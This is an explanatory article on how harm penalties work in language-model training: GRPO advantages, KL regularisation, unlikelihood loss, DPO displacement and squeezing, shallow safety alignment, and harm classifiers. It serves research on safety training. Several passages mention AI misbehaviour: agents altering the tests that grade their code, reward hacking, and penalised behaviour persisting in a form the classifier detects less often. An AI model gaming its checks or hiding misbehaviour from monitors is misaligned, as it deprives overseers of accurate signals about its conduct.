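# Penalising known harmful outputs in training: how it works and where it fails

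## What a harm penalty is

A harm penalty is any term in the training of a language model that makes the model less likely to produce outputs recognised as harmful. A word list, a classifier or a second language model usually identifies these outputs, and training uses the result to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Developers use harm penalties to reduce toxic language, instructions for crime or self-harm, and misconduct by models that work as agents, such as altering the tests that grade their code.

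### How training changes the probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, $p(x)=\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Every continuation, however harmful, has some probability, which a penalty can lower but not reduce to zero.

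Pretraining first sets the model's probabilities for each next token. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) defines the usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a large body of text. This loss doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so a model trained on web text can continue an insult as fluently as a recipe. Pretraining is followed by supervised fine-tuning, which applies much the same loss to a smaller set of example conversations, and then by reinforcement learning. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this pipeline as standard.

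In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it writes itself. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. One complete output is a rollout, and the reward is a number that scores it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* simplifies the policy-gradient update to a product of two quantities: the direction in which to move the weights to make the rollout more likely, and a score for how good the rollout was. The weights move in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

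Most algorithms compute the score by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline is roughly the reward that the policy earns on average, and the difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. It also means that a positive reward can act as a penalty. For example, a reward of 0.2 is a penalty when the baseline is 0.7, because the advantage is -0.5.

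### Comparing rollouts within a group

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

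$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. A recent safety study by Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used groups of eight.

Suppose a user asks for a reply to a rude comment, and a grader scores four rollouts for usefulness. A harm classifier (a program or model that returns a label or probability of harm) flags the last rollout, so the penalty subtracts 1 point from its score.

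| Rollout | Usefulness | Penalty | Reward | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain and polite | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.90 | +0.33 |
| B: witty | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.30 | +1.00 |
| C: vague | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.90 | +0.33 |
| D: very funny, contains a threat | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0 | +1.51 | −1.67 |

With the penalty, the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3, and D's advantage is −1.67. Training therefore pushes the policy away from D, the most useful answer and the only harmful one, whereas without the penalty it would have pushed the policy towards D. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so the tokens in D's jokes receive the same −1.67 as those in its threat.

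The penalty on D lowers the mean reward, so the advantages of A and C go from negative to positive even though their own rewards haven't changed. The policy now learns to give the vague answer more often. The arithmetic alone produces this effect, even if nobody has made a mistake about what counts as harm.

Raising D's penalty from 1 point to 2 lowers its advantage only from −1.67 to −1.72, and in a group of four the advantage can never fall below −1.73. The larger penalty mostly weakens the influence of the usefulness scores, shrinking the gap between the witty and plain answers' advantages from 0.67 to 0.28. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Lambert describes, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the same increase in the penalty would lower D's advantage from −0.5 to −1.25.

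When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), this is true however many of the rollouts are wrong. The same applies to harm. If all four replies had contained equally bad threats and had been equally useful, the penalty would have changed nothing. It affects training on prompts where the policy produces the harmful output only some of the time.

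### Staying close to the starting model

A policy trained to maximise reward for long enough can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The common safeguard is KL regularisation, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. It then penalises the policy for giving its rollouts higher probability than the reference model does. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of this KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

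For this set-up Lambert derives the policy that training would reach if it ran to the optimum:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The best policy is thus the reference model with each output reweighted by its reward. Subtracting a penalty c from an output's reward multiplies its odds against an unpenalised output by $e^{-c/\beta}$. With c at 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is about a seventh. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, it is about one in 70 billion. These figures are rough, because real runs stop far short of the optimum and GRPO rescales rewards, but the factor is never zero. A harmful output that the classifier fails to recognise receives no penalty, so it keeps its odds against equally rewarded harmless outputs while recognised harmful outputs become less likely.

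KL regularisation protects the fluency of the original model, but it also works partly against the penalty, because the harmful outputs came from that model. It was the most popular regulariser in training from human feedback as of 2026, according to Lambert, though many training runs for reasoning switch it off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that recent work sometimes omits it, even though its purpose is to prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Lee and colleagues kept it in their main setting with a coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the *DeepSeekMath* value.

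### Loss, reward and filter

A penalty can act on given text through the loss, or on the model's own outputs through the reward, as in the example of the four replies. In the first case, the developer has text with the unwanted tokens marked and adds a loss term that falls as the model gives those tokens less probability. The second case requires less from the classifier, because reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quark* that a classifier typically scores a finished text and gives no token-by-token feedback, so a developer cannot simply differentiate through it.

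The two routes also affect different harmful outputs. A loss on given text can lower the probability of things the model would hardly ever write, and can miss what it does write. A reward affects only outputs that appear in the rollouts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) observes that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model already generates consistently, and punishment has the same limit. Each run by Lee and colleagues had 76,800 rollouts. A behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs would most likely never appear in such a run, so it would not be penalised.

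What a model learns through reinforcement learning may carry over to new situations differently from what it learns through supervised fine-tuning. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate with absolute directions and was then tested on relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This is at most weak evidence about harm penalties, because navigation is a very different task from avoiding harmful outputs.

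A filter at deployment can use the same kind of classifier, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would write exactly what it did before if the filter were removed. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, one classifier screens users' prompts and another screens the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each answer together with its prompt and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. The successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

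Filters are quicker to change. OpenAI reports that an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, lets it update its safety policies in production in less time than retraining a classifier would take. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that safety training needs large datasets, a lot of computation and access to the training pipeline. But the penalty's effect is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too, whereas the filter stays on the developer's servers.

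The classifier's mistakes also do more harm in training than in filtering. If it misses a harmful output during training, that rollout earns a good reward and the update makes similar rollouts more likely, whereas a filter that misses the same output lets through only that one.

### From repetition to automated judges

Welleck and colleagues developed the first of these methods, unlikelihood training (2019), to stop language models from repeating themselves, not to prevent harm. Without it, when their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Unlikelihood training adds a loss term that lowers the probability of tokens the researchers select.

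Quark (2022) used a classifier to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. The classifier was Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Lu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 85,000 prompts and sorted the results by score into five bins. They put a special token naming the bin in front of each text, then trained the model on all five bins with the ordinary loss and KL regularisation towards the original model. They repeated this process with fresh samples. At test time, they put the token for the least toxic bin in front of the prompt. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035, and from 0.610 to 0.018 on story prompts from outside the training data, with little loss of fluency.

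Perspective API supplied both the reward and these measurements, so the figures partly reflect how well the model had fitted one service's scoring. Human raters saw a smaller difference. Comparing one text from each model, they judged Quark's less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%, and in most pairs they judged neither less toxic. Quark also trains the model on its own toxic samples, under the tokens for the worse bins, so the finished model has been trained to produce such text and is merely given a different token at test time.

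Later methods used a separate scorer for harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model on human judgements of harm, separate from the reward model for helpfulness, and described the combined objective as helpfulness with an added penalty term. Mu and colleagues (2024) split written rules into small true-or-false statements, such as that a refusal is judgemental, had a language model grade each one, and added the weighted result to the reward. By 2026 a general-purpose model could do all the scoring. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a single judge model scored answers to safety prompts for both safety and helpfulness on a five-point scale, and that score was the GRPO reward. Lee and colleagues also used no trained reward model. Their reward on harmful prompts was one minus a commercial judge's probability of harm. Together with a helpfulness term on other prompts,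 this reward cut the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench test against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

### Removed, suppressed or hidden

A fall of that size in the rate of flagged outputs does not show whether the penalty removed the behaviour, narrowly suppressed it or concealed it, which is the central question about the method. If the behaviour is narrowly suppressed, the model withholds it only on prompts that resemble the training prompts. If it is concealed, the misbehaviour persists in a form that the classifier detects less often.

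A harm penalty may suppress a behaviour without removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and warns that later training on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests for this. It measures the behaviour straight after suppression and again after further training, and checks that general ability has survived. The further training uses either the kind of data that first induced the behaviour or 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. A relapse after the reasoning examples is stronger evidence of suppression, because they are not meant to teach the behaviour, whereas the original data might teach it afresh. The test would miss hidden misbehaviour if the classifier that supplied the penalty was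 also used to measure the behaviour.

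## Making unwanted text less likely through the training loss

A developer who has examples of unwanted text can train a model to give that text less probability, without rollouts or a reward. The two main losses for this are the unlikelihood loss, which acts on single tokens, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which acts on pairs of whole answers. Both fairly reliably lower the probability of the text they target. But probabilities sum to one, so other text becomes more likely by the same total amount, and neither loss fully determines which text that will be.

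### The unlikelihood loss

At each position in a text, the loss that Welleck and colleagues devised takes a set $C$ of unwanted tokens and penalises the probability that the model gives them:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far. For a single unwanted token, the loss is 0.01 when the token's probability is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.9. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches one.

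A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An update on the unlikelihood loss lowers the unwanted token's score in proportion to its probability $p$, and raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability times $p/(1-p)$. The update therefore has a strong effect while the unwanted token is likely and a weaker one as the token becomes rare.

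This loss alone gives the model nothing to imitate. Welleck and colleagues therefore add it, with a weight $\alpha$, to the ordinary loss on the token $x_t$ that actually came next:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{UL}} - \log p(x_t \mid x)$$

The combined update always raises the correct token's score and lowers the unwanted token's score. Its effect on the remaining tokens depends on how likely the unwanted token was. With $\alpha$ at 1, their scores fall if the unwanted token's probability was below 0.5 and rise if it was above 0.5. So if a model gives an unwanted insult a probability of 0.8, the update also raises the scores of other insults, each in proportion to the probability it already had.

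Welleck and colleagues penalised words that had already appeared in the text, which a program can list without labels. Harm is harder to mark because someone has to decide which tokens are harmful. They also added a sequence-level loss, in which the model writes a continuation and the tokens that belong to repeated phrases are penalised. Half of the updates used this loss and half used the original loss, and fewer than 1,500 updates cut repetition substantially. Replacing the repetition check with a classifier that marks harmful spans would turn the same procedure into a penalty on harmful text in the model's own outputs.

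### Lowering one answer relative to another

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no token labels, only a judgement about which of two answers is better. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In safety training these are typically a refusal and a harmful answer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

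where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\beta$ has the same role as in KL regularisation. The bracket measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since training began. It starts at zero, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69.

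Each update pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with strength $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the current value of $\sigma$. The push weakens once the policy separates the pair well. DPO therefore penalises harmful answers, provided that they are the rejected ones.

The preference labels in widely used safety datasets often don't separate safe answers from harmful ones. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to label the answers in two of these datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" means only the safer answer in the pair. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because the preference label reflects helpfulness more than safety. Running DPO on the raw pairs would therefore often promote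 harmful text in the first dataset and penalise harmless text in the second.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous request: a harmful answer with probability 0.5, a harmful paraphrase of it with probability 0.3, and a refusal with probability 0.2. The developer has a training pair with the refusal labelled as better than the first answer, but nobody has labelled the paraphrase. The table gives two possible results of training.

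| | Start | Harmful answer pushed down, other scores fixed | Refusal loses probability too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Total harm | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

If the other scores stay fixed, the remaining answers divide the freed probability in their existing ratio, three to two in favour of the paraphrase. The labelled answer has lost nine tenths of its probability, but total harm has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.62. Reducing the labelled answer's probability to zero would lower total harm only to 0.60.

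The last column shows a worse outcome. The rejected answer falls to a tenth of its old probability and the preferred answer, a refusal, falls to half. The DPO loss improves even though the model is more harmful than before, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities and falls whenever the rejected answer loses proportionally more probability than the preferred one.

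In a real network the other scores do not stay fixed, because every answer depends on the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. Rephrasings of the rejected answers became less likely too, although none appeared in training. Their probability fell more slowly than that of the rejected answers, but faster than that of rephrasings of the preferred ones. A penalty on one harmful answer may therefore make its paraphrase less likely as well, contrary to the middle column. Unfortunately, the preferred answers also became less likely.

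### When training on refusals reduces refusing

Training can lower the loss as intended while making the preferred answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Across all the models and word pairs they reported, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21. Earlier work had attributed such drops to limited model capacity or to the interaction of many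 examples and tokens, but those explanations don't suffice when there is only one example and each answer is one token.

Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each token has a vector of weights, and its score is the inner product of that vector and the model's internal state. A DPO step on the pair raises the scores of other tokens according to how well their vectors line up with the difference $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, which presumably includes the sense of denial. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated word, or towards one with the opposite meaning.

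They then tried ordinary safety training on two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so the drop was not the result of trading safety for helpfulness.

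The training pairs were the main cause. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, and a general-purpose reward model picked the better one. So in most examples DPO was making a refusal less likely, and the two answers were as similar as "No" and "Never". The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what happens when every rejected answer is harmful, but the problem it shows is realistic because developers often sample pairs from a model that is already fairly safe. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal caused the same drop.

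To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

and a higher score means that the answers are more alike from the model's side. The derivation treats the internal states as if training could adjust each one freely, which is a considerable simplification. But the score held up in real training runs: on groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, its ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly, while a count of how many edits separate the two texts predicted almost nothing.

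Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding the ordinary loss on preferred answers, a remedy from several earlier papers, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. A third remedy replaced the sampled pairs with human-labelled answers from a varied set of models. These answers differed more from each other.

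*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If these gradients point in nearly the same direction, the two probabilities rise or fall together, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. This problem is likely when a refusal and a harmful answer share most of their wording.

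### The squeezing effect

Nearly every answer that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely. They found that the lost probability went to whatever the model was already most likely to produce, and named this the squeezing effect.

The effect occurs because DPO lowers an unwanted token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push is close to full strength when the token is already very rare. The unlikelihood loss lowers the score in proportion to $p$. DPO's push also raises every other score in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token gains most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, one such downward step of size 1 on the last token changes them to about 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The penalised token loses less than 0.01, but the most likely token gains 0.09, nearly all of it from the two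 other unpenalised tokens. A step of the same size on the unlikelihood loss would leave all four probabilities almost unchanged.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single softmax output, penalising an option lowers its probability and raises that of the option that was previously most likely. They describe two other patterns only as trends, namely that the remaining options tend to become less likely, and that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the penalised option is already rare. To check the prediction in language models, they tracked the token that the model currently rated most likely at each position of the preferred answers. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers had raised the log-probability of those answers by less, from −130 to −90.

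Whether squeezing makes a model more harmful depends on which answer was already most likely. If it was a refusal, squeezing may help, but if it was a harmful answer missing from the training pairs, the penalty makes that answer more likely. Ren and Sutherland also suggest that squeezing could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, since a more peaked distribution makes repetition more likely.

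The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely, so pushing their probability down causes less squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. The training used general chat data, in which the rejected answers were often reasonable. Using this method to penalise harmful text would first teach the model to write that text, which is a real danger if the later penalty works imperfectly. A safer way to get the same benefit is to sample the rejected answers from the model itself, because such answers are seldom very unlikely.

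Later work has mostly confirmed this explanation and looked for gentler ways to push down rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle images as well as text, and attributes it to rejected answers that were already unlikely. The factor $1-a$ in DPO often fails to weaken the push on these answers enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) weakens the downward push on the rejected answer and reports markedly less squeezing.

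*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the same framework, points out that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and methods for making models forget information also use negative gradients. The risk from negative gradients is probably smaller in GRPO, because it penalises rollouts that the policy has just produced.

### What changes inside the model

The losses act on outputs, so they don't specify what happens to the model's ability to produce harmful text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this question in an influential early paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

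They then compared the weights before and after DPO. Much of a language model consists of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how strongly the current text activates it. Some of these vectors make swear words more likely. DPO had left them intact, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But many tiny weight changes had together shifted the internal state so that it activated the neurons that add these vectors less strongly. Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

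In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account. They copied selected neurons' post-DPO activations into the original model and measured how far toxicity fell. In four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B, the toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers. Roughly half of the neurons' shifts reduced toxicity and the other half increased it, with a net reduction. Transferring the shifts of all the toxicity-reducing neurons lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that DPO achieved.

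The early study was wrong about where the change occurs, at least as a general account, but Yang and colleagues also found its main result, that the neurons' vectors had barely changed. Both studies looked at toxicity and DPO in fairly small models, so they offer limited evidence about penalties on more complicated behaviour.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much a safety-trained model's predictions differed from those of its base model, the version before safety training, at each position in a harmful answer. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Refusals also usually began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7%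 with "I am unable".

A few opening words can prevent most harmful answers because a base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Training can therefore make harmful answers rare by changing little except the opening.

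Neither kind of training corrects this by itself. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a policy that always opens with a refusal produces no rollouts with a harmful opening, so the penalty never applies to the tokens that would follow one. To fix this, Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts badly and then recovers. This extended the change further into the answer and often made the model more robust.

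*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the imbalance comes from generating text token by token. Early tokens influence every token after them, so the weights that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the weights that produce late tokens receive much less. On this view, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO all have the same bias.

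A model with shallow safety training can still have information about harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states at various points in harmful answers, after inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart at that marker as the answer went on, though the signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. This suggests ordinary safety training makes too little use of information the model already has.

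Two methods from 2026 move the effect of training beyond the opening of the response. Kumar and colleagues filtered mislabelled pairs out of their datasets and ordered the rest from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. They ran DPO in three stages, updating the reference model between stages. Compared with standard DPO, this cut harmful responses on three unfamiliar benchmarks by an average of 13.6 percentage points, with almost no over-refusal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the request, followed by a decision, before it answers. The change from the untrained model is then spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades in the answer. The paper still describes current safety training as shallow, but its evidence for this general claim is Qi and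 colleagues' measurements of older models.

### Searching for rare harmful outputs

Reinforcement learning penalises only the outputs it samples, so the penalty applies less often as bad outputs become rarer. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that a failure in one in a million outputs is still a serious risk for a system that answers billions of queries. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the policy's rare bad outputs so that the loss can reduce their probability.

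The second model aims at a distribution that favours outputs with low reward $r$ which the policy $p$ could still plausibly write:

$$q^*(s) \propto p(s)\,e^{-k\,r(s)}$$

Suppose the policy produces a good output with reward 5 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a bad output with reward −5 in the remaining one. With the constant $k$ at 1, the bad output has a probability of about 96% under the new distribution. Because the formula contains the policy's current probabilities, this distribution changes as the policy learns, and the search concentrates on the bad outputs that remain most likely.

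In each training step, the policy first samples its own outputs and receives an ordinary reinforcement learning update. The second model then proposes outputs, a reweighting step corrects for the difference between its distribution and $q^*$, and the loss lowers the policy's log-probability of the reweighted outputs. The second model trains alongside the policy. Zhao and colleagues chose an objective for it that rewards covering many kinds of bad output, because if it kept proposing one kind, the loss would not penalise the others.

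The first test of RePULSe was small enough that the probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. DistilGPT2, a very small model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained any word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then almost stopped reducing it. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

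The larger tests used chat models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, 20,000 prompts and answers of up to 100 tokens. For a given average reward, RePULSe generally produced fewer bad outputs than the alternatives, at least where bad outputs were already rare. It did so with half as many updates to the policy, because the second model used the other half of the samples. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, though that test covered only ten prompts. In these larger tests, the reward model used in training was also used to classify outputs as bad, so a bad output that it overrated would not be counted.

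The advantage depended on training the policy until it had nearly stopped improving. In settings where the policy could still improve a lot, standard methods with twice as many updates did better. Finding bad outputs may also be harder in a large model that starts out well behaved, because it gives the second model few examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work. The lowering step has the same form as the push that causes the squeezing effect, although the method would also work with a gentler loss. The developer also has to secure the second model, which is trained to produce harmful text.

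### Understanding harmful text without generating it

All of these methods lower the probability of text that the model has learned to write. Harmful text can instead be removed from the pretraining data, but a model that has never seen toxic language is worse at recognising it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, a method that separates the ability to understand harmful text from the ability to write it. A classifier marks the high-risk parts of each document. The model trains on the other tokens in the usual way, with the high-risk tokens left in the context, so it must use them to predict what follows. The loss gives it no incentive to produce the high-risk tokens. The masked version of SLUNG sets their loss to zero, and the other version applies the unlikelihood loss to them.

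In the main test, Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. They measured understanding by how well a simple classifier could separate toxic from harmless comments using the model's internal states. Models trained with either version of SLUNG scored higher on this measure than the model trained normally on the same documents, and their outputs were much less toxic. The model trained without the Reddit text wrote the least toxic continuations but was the worst at recognising toxicity. SLUNG's advantage persisted after the researchers fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions.

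A second experiment shows more clearly how much the penalty itself adds. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss on all tokens | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

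The untrained model's high figure comes from copying names out of the questions. After SLUNG, the model used "he" or "she" instead of names and still got many of the facts right, though fewer than after ordinary training. Most of the reduction in names came from leaving them out of the loss, which lowered the rate from 34.3% to 4.1% without any penalty. The unlikelihood loss lowered it by another 2.6 percentage points.

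In the toxicity test, the penalty also apparently made the model worse at ordinary writing in the style of the penalised documents. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 17.9 on harmless Reddit text for the unlikelihood version and 17.1 for the masked version. Wang and colleagues had already restricted the unlikelihood loss to text that the classifier scored above 0.99 for toxicity, because applying it to doubtful cases slightly degraded the model. They could still mask the doubtful cases, because mistakenly masking harmless text removes only a little training signal, whereas mistakenly penalising it trains the model to avoid harmless text.

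## Turning harm into a score

Before developers can penalise harmful text through the loss or the reward, they need a way to identify it. They usually write a policy, have people or models label examples according to it, and then train or prompt a scorer to reproduce the labels.

### From policy to number

Llama Guard, a model Meta released for screening conversations, is a well-documented example. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) divided harm into six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. They wrote guidelines for what is and isn't allowed in each. Some are strict. If a user expresses an intent to hurt themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as a violation, however supportive it is.

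The researchers then took opening prompts from a public dataset and had a Llama model write a mixture of compliant answers and refusals. In-house specialists labelled 13,997 prompt-answer pairs. The categories were very uneven, with 4,292 answers labelled as criminal planning and only 96 as self-harm, so the classifier had far less opportunity to learn to recognise self-harm.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard receives the guidelines, the conversation and an instruction to classify either the user's message or the assistant's. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first token.

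Suppose the probability is 0.93. A developer can multiply it by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the reward, or can subtract a fixed amount whenever the probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Neither penalty necessarily reflects how bad the output is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that a higher score from Perspective API means greater certainty that a text is toxic, not greater toxicity. An obvious but mild insult can therefore receive a larger penalty than an ambiguous threat.

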